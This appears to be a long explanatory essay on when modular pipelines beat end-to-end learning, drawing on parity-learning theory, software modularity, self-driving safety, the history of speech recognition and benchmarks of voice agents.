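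Wies and colleagues instead arranged the secret bits in a tree. The first eight labels give the parities of pairs of secret bits, the next four give the parities of pairs of those results, the next two combine those four in the same way, and the last is the answer. The network learns to produce all 15 labels in order. Each label depends on only two earlier values, and 32 bits contain only 496 possible pairs, so each step is easy to find.

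In use, the network must build on its own earlier results, which may be wrong. Wies and colleagues show that the error rates at worst add up, as in the three-stage chain, so 15 steps that each fail in 0.1% of cases give a wrong answer in at most 1.5% of cases.

They tested this on a Transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. It learned the 32-bit task easily with the intermediate labels, but without them it had learned nothing about the task after more than two million training steps.

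They also extended the proof from parity to every task a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the work grows like a fixed power of the input's size instead of, say, doubling with each extra bit. A network can learn any of these tasks efficiently if it is given labels for enough steps. Without those labels, some of them can't be learned in polynomial time by any method, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold.

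The practical difficulty is knowing how many steps are enough. The parity result uses a number of labels that grows with the input, and the paper leaves open whether a few would be enough and which tasks need decomposing. The impossibility result for parity also has an exception, because a version of gradient descent that uses random samples can learn parities from a specially designed starting point.

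### A shortage of data or of computing?

Slightly more than 32 examples are almost always enough to identify the secret subset of the 32 bits, and a computer can find it immediately by solving linear equations modulo 2. So the difficulty in the parity results is that gradient descent can't find the subset in reasonable time, even when it has enough examples.

Theory from 2025 and 2026 makes the same separation more generally. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) considers a system that reaches its answer by applying one unknown rule T times. If the learner sees only the final answer, and not the intermediate results, the number of examples it needs grows at most in proportion to T. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) proves that the number doesn't depend on T at all when the learner sees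 every step. When it sees only the answer, almost any growth between none and proportional is possible, depending on the kind of rule. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) also gives an upper bound proportional to the number of steps, but with a further factor of 1/ε. A hundred steps might therefore require a hundred times as much data, which could be impractical, although the growth isn't exponential.

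The computing gap is much larger. Joshi and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, learning from final answers alone can take an infeasible amount of computing, even when each step is a simple weighted vote. They also show that learning from labelled steps is fast. They call the advantage of labelled steps here "computational, rather than statistical".

The case for modules narrows further because the results above assume that every step uses the same rule, while perception, prediction and planning are different tasks. Joshi and colleagues note that when each step has its own rule, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to T even if the learner sees all the steps. Labelling the steps then saves a lot of computation but, in the worst case, little data. Computation and data are hard to separate for a network trained by gradient descent, because each training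 update uses up examples. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) cites a lower bound on the order of n^k samples for finding k secret bits among n.

Results for end-to-end methods are more favourable in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from scores for its own attempts. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that a single score for a whole attempt is statistically about as useful as a score for every step, up to a polynomial factor in the number of steps. The proof requires data that cover the situations the improved system will meet, which are hardest to get for rare failures. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that final outcomes reveal a bad step only to the extent that the step changes them. A detector that misses a pedestrian on the pavement usually causes no crash, so crash records contain little information about the mistake.

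### The same help inside one model

Defenders of end-to-end learning can accept most of this and still reject modules. In the line-slope experiment, the successful system was one network with an extra target for its middle layer, and Wies and colleagues also trained a single network on all the labels. These extra targets, which engineers call auxiliary outputs, make a network produce useful intermediate information during training without requiring the final product to be built from separate parts.

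Once a network has learned the steps, it may not need to produce them. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, trained a simplified Transformer on parity with all the steps visible, then hid them one level of the tree at a time. For 16 secret bits, this takes four stages. The trained network gives the answer in a single pass, and the number of examples it needs for training stays polynomial. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a similar result for a one-layer network. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, the network forms its own intermediate results, but its training tasks start with a short parity and add one bit at a time. In each case somebody still divides the problem, but in the training plan instead of the finished system.

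Pretraining, which means training a network on broad data before its main task, can supply useful intermediate representations without such a plan. Glasmachers suggests starting from an existing vision network. But pretraining one part doesn't help if the error signal can't get through the others. When he gave his digit recogniser good visual filters in advance and stacked four untrained modules on top, the system still failed to learn.

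Simulation can produce as many near-collisions as engineers want, which addresses the shortage of rare examples in training. It is less useful for proving that a car is safe, because someone must first show that the simulator matches real traffic. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* describes that step as harder than building a safe vehicle.

None of these methods makes failures independent. An auxiliary output that reports pedestrians uses many of the same layers as the steering command, so one fault can corrupt both. Engineers can multiply failure probabilities only if the failures are independent, which requires different sensors, separately trained networks and preferably different training data. But those networks need not divide driving into perception, prediction and planning. Two monolithic models with different sensors could provide the redundancy if a validation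 layer could reliably choose between them when they disagreed. The rare-failure argument therefore supports separate checks much more strongly than it supports the classic pipeline.

### What the view predicts

This view predicts that pipelines will do best where examples of the separate steps are plentiful and examples of the whole task are scarce. Like the first view, it predicts that their lead will shrink as complete examples accumulate. It also predicts that teams moving to end-to-end training will keep labels for intermediate steps, at least during training, and that removing those labels will hurt performance most on tasks with many dependent steps.

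The two views differ on rare, serious failures. If separation makes these failures controllable, products that can kill people should keep an independently built check even when data are abundant and the main model is end to end. Dictation on a phone keyboard doesn't need one, because a misheard word does little harm. It would be strong evidence against this view if a driverless service relied on one network with no separate check and had fewer fatal crashes than human drivers over several hundred million miles. The operator could then measure the failure rate directly instead of multiplying the failure rates of separate components, but the result would apply only to the software used on those miles.

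## The view that repair, accountability and industry structure keep modules alive

Even when a company knows its product's failure rate, it must find the cause of each failure, fix it without breaking anything else, and explain the failure to a customer, a regulator or a court. One argument for modules is that they make this work easier, whatever their effect on accuracy. Economists and management scholars make a related argument, that modules suit the way companies divide up work and buy parts from each other.

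### Where to put the boundaries

Programmers were arguing half a century ago that modules make software easier to repair. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) listed the benefits that people expected. Separate groups could write modules with little communication, a programmer could change one drastically without changing the others, and a newcomer could study the system one module at a time. He also quoted a 1970 textbook on how engineers can trace an error to one module and so have less to search.

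Parnas asked where to draw the boundaries between modules. His example was a small indexing program that reads lines of text, produces every version of each line that can be made by moving words from the front to the end, and sorts all the versions alphabetically. Most programmers would make each step a module. But all those modules would then work directly on the stored text, so packing the characters differently in memory would mean changing every one. Parnas instead made one module handle all storage. The others get characters from it by position, so they don't have to change when the storage does.

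He concluded that each module should hide a decision that is difficult or likely to change, and that it is "almost always incorrect" to start from a flowchart of the processing steps. The classic driving pipeline follows such a flowchart, from perception to prediction, planning and control. The list of objects passed between these modules is the sort of shared format he warned about, because adding a new kind of object, such as a goose, can mean changing every module that reads the list. His argument supports modules in general but counts against this pipeline's boundaries.

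Parnas also pointed out that two programs with different modules could be identical once assembled. Only the people who change the program need the modules, so programmers can keep them in the source code even if they vanish from the running program. Engineers can't do this with a neural network because they have no readable version of it to edit. Any module boundaries they want have to exist in the running system, where they may reduce accuracy.

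### The same fault in two systems

Suppose a self-driving car passes a cyclist with a gap of 0.9 metres, when its makers want at least 1.5. The car's software has four stages and logs the output of each. Engineers compare the log with the video.

| Stage | Logged output | Check against the video |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Cyclist near the kerb, parked car beyond | Correct |
| Prediction | Cyclist will move out to pass the parked car | Correct |
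| Planning | Path that leaves a gap of 0.9 metres | Too close |
| Control | Steering within 5 centimetres of the path | Correct |

The first wrong entry is in planning. To confirm the fault, the engineers can change the planner, rerun it on the logged predictions and see whether the new path leaves enough room. They can also explain to the cyclist that the car detected her and predicted her move correctly, but the planned path left her too little room.

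A monolithic model's log holds the camera images, the steering command and a huge number of learned values with no agreed meaning. The engineers know the car passed too close, but not whether the network estimated the distance wrongly, failed to predict the cyclist's move or treated 0.9 metres as enough. Each cause calls for different training examples. They can edit the parked car out of the recording and run the network again, but such tests rule out only some of the causes. Mauricio Muñoz, a research engineer at AI Sweden, says in Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that finding where an end-to-end system went wrong is "just short of impossible".

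Next they have to collect or simulate new examples, retrain the network and run a regression test to check that nothing else has broken. Retraining can change anything the network does. By the 3/N rule, they need 30,000 cases without a failure to show that a situation goes wrong less than once in 10,000. If the company tests 100 kinds of situation, the full test takes 3 million simulated cases. With a hand-written planner, the engineers could add a minimum gap that applies only to cyclists. If five of the 100 situations involve cyclists, 150,000 cases are enough.

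That twentyfold saving comes mostly from the hand-written rule. If the planner is a neural network, retraining it could change how the car drives in all 100 situations, so the engineers would need the 3 million cases again. The module boundary would then let them skip only the separate tests of perception and prediction, though it would still make the fault far easier to find.

### Modules that learn each other's mistakes

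*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, described why learned systems are expensive to maintain. Technical debt is the future work that engineers take on when they build something quickly. The paper's best-known principle is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If one input to a learned model changes, the model may come to use all its other inputs differently, so engineers can't improve one input in isolation.

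People could fairly use this principle against monolithic models, but the paper is largely about systems that contain many models, and it gives reasons to doubt that a boundary between two learned modules isolates them. For example, a model may adapt to an error in its input, so that correcting the error makes the model's output worse.

In the cyclist example, suppose the perception module reports gaps 20% too short, so that 1.5 metres comes out as 1.2. A planner trained on human drivers who leave 1.5 metres learns to aim for a reported gap of 1.2. When the perception team fixes the error, the planner still aims for 1.2 metres, which is now the true distance, so the car passes cyclists 30 centimetres closer than before. The car drives worse even though the perception module scores better on its own tests and the planner hasn't changed.

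Sculley and colleagues describe an "improvement deadlock", in which engineers have stacked models that each correct the one before, until improving any one of them makes the whole system worse. They also warn that when a team uses another team's output without telling them, that output becomes risky to change. Readable interfaces probably encourage such reuse, since a list of objects is easier to reuse than a vector.

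One remedy in the paper is to keep a frozen copy of the old signal until the teams that use it have checked the new one, although the copy goes stale. Another is to build the corrections into the original model, which leaves fewer modules. The paper draws on experience and doesn't measure how often these problems occur. Still, a team that changes one learned module may have to retrain the later ones and test everything, much as it would with a monolithic model.

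### Koopman on staff and safety evidence

Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, understands why companies like end-to-end learning. He tells Yoshida that with it they need fewer people to label objects in images and fewer programmers to write the "glue code" between modules, and that the first 90% of the job takes much less work. He calls the approach "seductive" for carmakers but dangerous for safety.

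The saving may be smaller than it looks. Sculley and colleagues suggest that at least 95% of the code in a mature machine learning system might be glue code, but much of that code gets data into and out of models, and a monolithic model needs it too.

Koopman's objections are mostly about evidence. He says a robotaxi rebuilt end to end is "a completely different vehicle", and anyone who claims the old safety data carry over is making "a really suspect claim". Any software update raises this problem, but a company that replaces one module can at least show which parts it left unchanged. A company with a long safety record also has more to lose by starting again.

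In a set of slides, Koopman (2024) lists further requirements, including that a car has no behaviour that would justify a recall, even if its overall risk is acceptable. For example, a car might have fewer crashes than human drivers but regularly drive past stopped school buses. Its maker would have to find and fix the cause, and the low crash rate wouldn't help it do so.

An older worry of his also applies to modules. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, he imagines training a car around people in orange safety shirts. The network might learn to recognise either the people or the shirts. A learned perception module could make the same mistake. Engineers could see from its log that it missed a pedestrian, but not that it did so because the pedestrian wasn't wearing an orange shirt.

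Koopman wants end-to-end systems to have a middle layer that people can "wiretap". Mathias Pillin, chief technology officer of Bosch Mobility, also favours a structured middle, with blocks for perception, fusion and planning that engineers can train together. Yoshida reports that when someone at a conference asked Pillin how interpretable the interfaces between the blocks were, he either had no good answer or misunderstood the question. This is a serious gap because, as Glasmachers warns, a module's label doesn't guarantee what it has learned.

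### Watchmakers and warm rooms

The organisational case starts with a parable that the economist Herbert Simon told in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches with 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, and it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on.

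If there is a 1% chance of an interruption at each part, Tempus has to make about 2.3 million attempts to add a part for every watch he finishes, and Hora fewer than 1,200. Tempus therefore takes about two thousand times as long. (Simon's own estimate was four thousand. His shortcut counts five parts for each of Hora's attempts, when nine attempts in ten get through all ten parts.)

The parable is a poor model of training a network. Engineers save copies as training proceeds, so they lose little work if it is interrupted. The parable fits maintenance better, because a failed change to one module leaves the others intact.

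Simon's more useful idea is the *nearly decomposable* system, in which interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. He pictured a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. After a few hours the cubicles within a room are at almost the same temperature, while the rooms may still differ for days. In the short run each room behaves almost independently. Over a longer period it depends on the other rooms only through their overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the changes.

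An interface between modules works if the few values it passes on contain everything the next module needs. The usual values leave out the speaker's intonation in "this is my niece, Lucy" and the legs of the chickens in Tesla's video. Simon argued that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature because they can evolve quickly, but his argument doesn't establish whether driving or translation is nearly decomposable.

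### Designs that copy the organisation

Melvin Conway, a computer programmer, argued in a 1968 article that organisations produce designs that copy their own lines of communication. Softpanorama's *Conway law* reprints the article. In one of his examples, a research firm put five people on a COBOL compiler and three on an ALGOL compiler. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

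Conway reasoned that two parts of a system can work together only if their designers agreed on an interface. If two groups have no way to talk, the organisation can't effectively pursue a design that requires them to communicate. A carmaker with separate perception and planning departments would thus tend to build separate perception and planning modules, and might never seriously consider anything else. Conway noted that the big jumps in compiler design came when new groups entered the field, first a small university team and then an independent software house.

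Softpanorama also mentions research at Harvard Business School that found more modular products among distributed teams. The causation could run either way, since a company might divide its staff to suit a design it had already chosen. *The Other Disruption* (2017) similarly argues that Samsung, as a newcomer, could challenge the iPhone because it wasn't locked into an older way of making phones. But it adds that established firms can survive such changes, and some thrive on them.

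### The option to replace one part

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark gave modules a financial value in their book *Design Rules* (2000). A modular design gives its owner options, in the financial sense of a right without an obligation. Engineers can try a new version of one module, keep it if it is better and go back to the old one if it isn't.

Suppose a product has four parts, and a new version of each is equally likely to add 10 points of value or to lose 10. If the company can choose part by part, it gains an average of 5 points from each, or 20 in all. If it has to accept or reject all four new versions together, it accepts only when the total is positive and gains an average of 7.5, so the same experiments are worth nearly three times as much when the product is divided into parts.

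The calculation assumes that the gains add up, which Sculley and colleagues doubt for learned modules. It also treats progress as a series of uncertain attempts to improve separate parts, whereas one training run on better data may improve everything a network does. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (2004) used a simulation to study the choice of module boundaries and found that dividing a system too finely makes it unstable, while dividing it too little can leave designers stuck early with an inferior design.

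Baldwin and Clark's evidence came from computers. In the 1960s IBM designed its System/360 as a family of compatible machines with standard connection points, and other firms began selling, without IBM's permission, devices that plugged into them. By 1980 more than 200 firms had entered the industry, and 80% of them made modules instead of whole systems. In a retrospective, Baldwin admits she and Clark assumed "without much thought" that companies' structures mirror the structure of their products. She also says that tracing how parts depend on one another costs so much that most companies wait for errors to reveal the dependencies.

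An industry of specialised suppliers needs interfaces between the products that companies sell each other, but not within each product. For example, if Wayve succeeds in selling one driving model to many carmakers, the industry will be modular even though the model isn't.

### When integration wins

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued that the better design depends on whether the product is good enough for its customers yet. In a 2004 talk, transcribed in Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014), he said that interface standards restrict engineers so much that they have to settle for less than the best possible performance. A company whose product still falls short needs that performance. Integrated companies such as IBM therefore dominated early computing.

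However, products usually improve faster than customers' needs grow, so most buyers eventually have more performance than they can use. The lost performance then matters less. According to *OSBC2004* (2004), a listener's notes on the talk, specialised companies now win on speed, responsiveness and customisation.

The Christensen Institute's *Modularity Theory* gives three conditions for a modular interface. People on both sides must know which attributes matter, they must be able to measure them, and interactions across the interface must be predictable. An object list in a driving system meets the second condition fairly well but has difficulty meeting the first, as Dolgov's objection to fixed lists of variables implies.

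Speech recognition and translation fit Christensen's theory poorly. In both, engineers built pipelines while accuracy was poor and moved to single networks as it improved, the reverse of the order he described. His defenders could reply that he was writing about companies, and one company could build every stage of a recogniser. They could also say that end-to-end networks weren't yet workable. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean his theory explains little about when the two fields switched.

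### Which fields should switch, and when

| Argument | Where modules should last | When a field should switch |
|---|---|---|
| Repair and accountability | Where somebody has to explain or correct individual errors | When errors are cheap, or engineers can trace faults inside a network |
| Simon | Where a few readings carry all that the next stage needs | When the information lost between stages causes many errors |
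| Conway | In large organisations with a team for each stage | When a new or reorganised team takes over |
| Baldwin and Clark | Where many teams can test improvements separately | When improving everything together gains more |
| Christensen | Where the product is already good enough | Integrated designs first, modular ones later |

If the repair argument is right, dictation should have switched early, because the user can retype a wrong word. Unlike the first two views, the argument doesn't imply that the case for modules will weaken as data accumulate. Search helps distinguish it from the argument about rare failures. A bad search result rarely endangers anyone, so there is little need for independent safety checks, but Google's engineers still have to work out why a page ranks where it does, and they have given this as a reason for hand-tuned signals.

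Conway's argument fits Wayve, a new company that chose end-to-end learning from the start, but it doesn't explain translation well. Baidu and Google both had large statistical systems and still adopted neural ones within a couple of years. Perhaps their translation teams were small enough to change course quickly, but a theory that has to be adjusted this way after the fact doesn't predict much.

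In driving, the two arguments conflict directly. Christensen argues for integration wherever a product isn't good enough, which includes a car that can't yet handle rare dangers safely. Koopman wants such a car to have readable parts, because engineers most often have to repair and explain products that are unsafe. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo tried end-to-end tools and concluded that they offered too few safety guarantees, while Tesla and Wayve have gone further towards integration.

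The conflict is less severe if a system can be integrated without being monolithic. The Open Group's *Product Architecture* gives Christensen's definition, under which two parts are interdependent if one cannot be created independently of the other. Jointly trained modules meet this definition even when people can read what passes between them.

A company can also choose where to put its strictest interface. A proposed path is a series of positions and times, so it meets the institute's three conditions much better than a list of everything that matters on a street. Waymo (2026) puts its validation layer after the path is proposed and checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws. The components before that layer can then share any learned information that helps with driving. But the checker still needs the positions of other road users, and getting them from the same perception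 system would bring back the problem of shared failures.

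## Speech recognition: does joint training beat separate parts when data is plentiful?

Speech recognition is a good field for testing whether end-to-end learning wins once there is enough data. Companies have tens of thousands of hours of transcribed speech, a misheard word rarely hurts anyone, and several groups have built both modular and end-to-end recognisers and published the scores.

### The classic recogniser, step by step

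A classic recogniser searches for the word sequence W that is most probable given the audio X. By Bayes' rule, this is the sequence with the highest value of

P(X | W) × P(W)

P(X | W) is how likely the audio would be if someone had said those words, and P(W) is how likely someone is to say them. The pronunciation dictionary turns the words into phonemes, and the acoustic model scores the slices of audio against those phonemes to compute P(X | W). The language model computes P(W). *Tide* and *tied* have the same phonemes, so they get the same acoustic score, and the system chooses between them because the language model assigns a higher probability to "the tide was out" than to "the tied was out".

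The program can't score every sequence, because a vocabulary of 200,000 words allows about 10⁵³ sequences of ten words. Its search instead works through the audio from start to finish, extending the best partial sequences and dropping the rest.

*RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech* (Lüscher, Beck and colleagues, 2019) shows that building such a system takes a lot of human judgement. To train an acoustic model, engineers need a label for every slice of audio, but a transcript gives only the words. The team began by spreading each recording's phonemes evenly over its length. They trained a simple statistical model on this crude alignment, used the model to move the boundaries, and repeated this many times. They then gave the same phoneme different labels depending on its neighbours. With 12,001 labels, the system got 10.0% of words wrong on the harder test recordings, compared with 15.9% with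 9,001 labels and 12.3% with 20,001.

They also had to decide how much weight to give the language model. Multiplying the logarithm of its probability by 11 to 13 worked best, although the formula implies a weight of 1. (The acoustic model counts neighbouring slices as separate evidence even when they contain nearly the same sound, so its scores are too confident.)

A hybrid speech recogniser is a classic recogniser with a neural acoustic model. The field switched to hybrids around 2012, as Li recounts in *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021). In Lüscher and colleagues' system, replacing the acoustic model roughly halved the errors without any end-to-end training. With the same language model, the error rate fell from 8.4% to 4.4% on clean recordings and from 23.1% to 10.0% on the harder ones.

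### Three ways to avoid aligning sound and text

An end-to-end recogniser maps audio directly to letters or pieces of words. A second of speech contains about 100 slices of audio but perhaps only 15 letters, and nobody has marked which slices belong to which letter. Li describes three designs that deal with this problem.

**Connectionist temporal classification (CTC)** outputs either a letter or a "blank" for every slice of audio. The program then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so *t, t, e, a, blank, m, m, blank* becomes *team*. Many sequences produce the same word, and training raises their total probability.

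Suppose the audio has two slices and the right answer is the single letter *a*. The network gives *a* a probability of 0.6 in the first slice and 0.5 in the second, and otherwise predicts a blank. Three sequences are correct:

- *a, a*: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- *a, blank*: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- *blank, a*: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

The total is 0.80. Training pushes it towards 1 without anyone deciding which slice contains the letter.

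The multiplication assumes that, given the audio, the output for one slice doesn't depend on the outputs for the others. A CTC network is therefore poor at learning which letters tend to follow which. This helps explain why Graves and Jaitly's 2014 network, which used CTC, gained so much from a separate language model.

**Attention** models write the text one piece at a time. Before writing each piece, the network calculates a weight for every slice of audio and uses those weights to average the slices. It learns how to calculate the weights along with everything else, so training also produces the alignment. Each piece also depends on the text so far, which removes CTC's independence assumption. But the basic design needs the whole recording before it can write anything, and it does badly on long recordings.

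**Transducers** combine two networks, one for the audio so far and one for the text so far. At each step, a small third network either outputs a piece of text or moves on to the next slice of audio. Training adds up the probabilities of every sequence of these moves that produces the right transcript. Because a transducer never needs later audio, it can show words while someone is still speaking, and it became the most popular end-to-end design in industry.

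### Hours of speech and error rates

The best way to test the first view would be to train both designs on increasing amounts of the same data. Lüscher and colleagues came close to this using LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook recordings. With 100 hours of speech, their hybrid got 5.8% of words wrong on clean recordings and their attention model got 14.7% wrong. With 960 hours, the error rates were 4.4% and 4.8%. On the harder recordings, the gap shrank from 22 percentage points to about five.

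The comparison wasn't equal, because only the hybrid had a language model, built from separate text. But the hybrid kept its lead when the team gave both designs strong neural language models, reaching a 5.0% error rate on the harder recordings. The paper gives two slightly different scores for the final attention model, and the hybrid made over 40% fewer errors by either one.

At Google, an end-to-end model trained on more data had already beaten the production hybrid. Chiu, Sainath and colleagues (2017), in *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, trained an attention model on 12,500 hours of voice searches. It got 5.6% of words wrong on voice search, against the hybrid's 6.7%, and 4.1% on dictation, against 5.0%. Both systems used a large separate language model to re-rank their best guesses, but even without it the attention model still had a lower error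 rate on voice search, at 5.8%. Unlike the hybrid, the attention model had to receive the whole utterance before producing a word.

Microsoft's first attempts with a transducer, which can transcribe as the user speaks, were less successful. In *Improving RNN Transducer Modeling for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2019), a plain transducer had a word error rate of 9.94% on one test, against the hybrid's 9.35%, and the best version only matched the hybrid. In *Developing RNN-T Models Surpassing High-Performance Hybrid Models with Customization Capability* (2020), Li, Zhao and colleagues trained both designs on 65,000 hours of speech. Their best transducer had an error rate of 8.88%, against 9.34% for the hybrid. Another version still reached 9.05% while waiting for less future audio than the hybrid.

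The winning transducers had 147 million parameters, while the hybrid's acoustic model had 63 million. A transducer of about the hybrid's size scored 9.81%, which was worse than the hybrid. The hybrid also needed a language model of around five gigabytes, so whether the second comparison is fairer depends on whether one counts that model.

Google's on-device recogniser beat the conventional system by a similar margin. *A Streaming On-Device End-to-End Model* (Sainath, He and colleagues, 2020) reports a word error rate of 6.1% on voice search, against 6.6% for the conventional system. The transducer alone was worse than both, at 6.8%. The team lowered the error rate by adding an attention model that re-scored the transducer's best guesses, and they left the transducer unchanged while training the attention model.

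| Comparison | Hours of speech | Hybrid errors | End-to-end errors | Main inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lüscher and colleagues, harder recordings | 100 | 18.6% | 40.8% | Only the hybrid had a language model |
| The same | 960 | 10.0% | 15.4% | The same |
| Chiu and colleagues, voice search | 12,500 | 6.7% | 5.6% | The attention model needed the whole utterance |
| Li and colleagues, 13 uses | 65,000 | 9.34% | 9.05% | The transducer's network was over twice as large |
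| Sainath and colleagues, voice search | Not stated | 6.6% | 6.1% | The systems learned from different data |

The test recordings differ from row to row, so error rates can be compared only within a row. Still, the hybrid had the lower error rate when data was scarce and the higher one when data was plentiful, as the first view predicts.

But whether a field has enough data depends on the method as well as the number of hours. Chiu and colleagues' first model, trained on the same 12,500 hours, scored 9.2% and would have lost badly. Most of the improvement came from better training methods and changes such as using pieces of words instead of letters. On LibriSpeech, Li lists an end-to-end system from 2020 that reached 3.9% on the harder recordings with the same 960 labelled hours, well below the 2019 hybrid's 5.0%. Unlike the hybrid, it also trained on artificially altered copies of the recordings.

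The two winning transducers also relied on detailed timing information during training. Li and colleagues first trained the audio part of theirs to recognise when each word occurred. For a mid-sized model, this cut the error rate from 10.55% to 9.33%, a much larger gain than the final margin over the hybrid. Google used a conventional recogniser to mark when each speaker stopped, then penalised the new model during training for closing the microphone too early or too late. This fits the second view, that teams would keep labels for intermediate steps after giving up the pipeline.

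With plentiful data, joint training cut errors by about 16% in Google's 2017 comparison, 8% in its 2020 comparison and 3 to 5% at Microsoft. Putting a neural network inside the old acoustic model had a much larger effect, halving errors. Companies may have cared more about size. Google's conventional system took up about 87 gigabytes, while the jointly trained one took up 0.18, small enough to run on a phone.

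### Why products changed later than benchmarks

In 2021, Li wrote that end-to-end models led most benchmarks but that a large share of commercial recognisers were still hybrids. Accuracy was only one requirement, and *Streaming End-to-end Speech Recognition For Mobile Devices* (He, Sainath and colleagues, 2018) had listed others for phones, including working in real time, handling the many rare uses and using the owner's contact list.

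Transducers solved the problem of showing words in real time, but they introduced a delay of their own. A transducer can wait for more audio before outputting a word, and training does not penalize the delay. Microsoft's 2019 models lagged by 300 to 780 milliseconds on average. Engineers reduced the lag by excluding late alignments from training or by rewarding early output, which sometimes slightly reduced accuracy.

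Rare names were harder to recognise. For example, an English recogniser's training data may not include the Chinese names in a user's contact list. A hybrid system can temporarily raise the probability of those names in its language model. Engineers tried giving end-to-end networks the list as an extra input, but this worked poorly with more than about 1,000 phrases. A more popular method uses a separate component to raise the scores of listed phrases during the search. Google's 2019 recogniser for the Pixel 4 phone had such a component, which Prabhavalkar and colleagues describe as critical for accurate results. For very long lists, Li praises a separate network that corrects the finished transcript.

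Adapting to a new subject caused similar trouble. A hospital may have thousands of written reports and no recordings of doctors dictating them. The owner of a hybrid can simply retrain the language model on the reports, but an end-to-end network learns from speech paired with text. Li and colleagues compared several remedies on a new subject for which they had 1.5 million sentences and no speech. One of their transducers started at 14.75% errors:

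- Re-ranking its guesses with a new language model brought the rate to 14.51%.
- Adding a network that corrects spelling brought it to 13.85%.
- Retraining the whole transducer on synthetic speech made from the sentences raised it to 19.72%, because the audio part adapted to the artificial voices.
- Retraining everything except the audio part on the same synthetic speech brought it to 13.69%.

The best remedy thus treated one part of the network as an acoustic model and the rest as something like a language model. Researchers later made that division explicit by building a transducer in which one block works exactly as a language model, and engineers can update that block with text alone.

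After speech recognition switched to end-to-end training, engineers added separate components or divided up the network again to handle names and new subjects. This counts against the first view, which implies that they shouldn't need to add modules back. The additions were small, however, and end-to-end systems still replaced the old pipeline. According to Prabhavalkar and colleagues, Google's 2021 recogniser for the Pixel 6 was the best the company had released and significantly better than its 80-gigabyte cloud system.

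Some of the problems Li described had no good solution in 2021. Engineers can easily add a new word to a hybrid system by writing it into the dictionary, but an end-to-end network has no such list. A network could also learn to write "5:45" for "five forty-five" but not for "a quarter to six" if its training data contained no examples of the second phrase.

The switch now looks complete, at least among recognisers whose design is public. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), as updated to March 2026, compares 86 systems. All the open ones produce text with CTC, a transducer, an attention-based decoder or a large language model. The best has an average error rate of 5.42% on short English recordings, and six of the top ten join an audio network to a language model already trained on large amounts of text. This is another way to use text that has no matching recordings,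 and it brings a language model back inside the recogniser. The best CTC system ranks only 34th, but CTC and transducer models are much faster, which keeps them useful for long recordings. Hybrids are still used in research, and *A Comparative Analysis on ASR System Combination* (2025) includes them among the designs it examines.

### Voice assistants and the return of the cascade

As speech recognisers merged their separate parts into a single model, they also became parts of larger systems. Many voice assistants are cascades in which a recogniser transcribes the user, a large language model decides what to say or do, and a speech synthesiser reads out the reply. A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio, with no separate recogniser or synthesiser. According to *VAmoS Bench* (2026), the parts of a cascade are easier to control or replace, but a speech-to-speech model may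 be faster and may keep information that a transcript loses.

The delays of a cascade's three stages add up, but in one test a cascade answered almost as quickly as a speech-to-speech model. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) compared agents that negotiate freight prices by playing the same recordings of one speaker to two cascades and to GPT-Live, a speech-to-speech model from OpenAI. The median wait for an answer was 2.6 seconds for one cascade, 3.1 for the other and 2.4 for GPT-Live. The difference between GPT-Live and the faster cascade was too small to distinguish from chance.

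The faster cascade had the shorter median wait both when the agent used a tool, such as a price checker (2.8 seconds against 3.1), and when it didn't (1.8 against 2.1). GPT-Live was faster overall because it used tools in a third of its responses, while the cascade used them in two thirds. The cascade also had an advantage, since it ran on the same computer as the test program and GPT-Live's audio travelled over the internet. But the recogniser added almost nothing to the wait, because it nearly always finished before a separate detector decided that the caller had stopped talking.

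Accuracy differed much more. The cascades' transcripts got about 13% of money amounts wrong, against 2.9% for GPT-Live. The cascades also sometimes mistook the short sounds listeners make to show they are paying attention for agreement. In 5 of 30 calls designed to test this, a cascade registered a deal after the listener said "ok" over the agent. GPT-Live never did so in 15 calls. Both cascades used the same recogniser with its default settings, so a better recogniser or a simple confirmation step might remove much of the difference. GPT-Live's transcript also arrives separately from its answer, so its low error rate doesn't prove the model always acted on the right amount.

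*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested more systems, using simulated calls to airline, personnel and computer-support desks. To pass on accuracy, an agent had to make exactly the right changes to a database, keep to the company's policies and say details such as confirmation codes correctly. The best of seven cascades passed in 50.4% of calls and the best of three speech-to-speech models in 46.7%, a difference within the margin of error. The speech-to-speech models scored 0.82 to 0.83 out of 1 for the timing of their replies, and the cascades scored 0.28 to 0.58. The most accurate cascades took over five seconds on average to reply when they had to use a tool.

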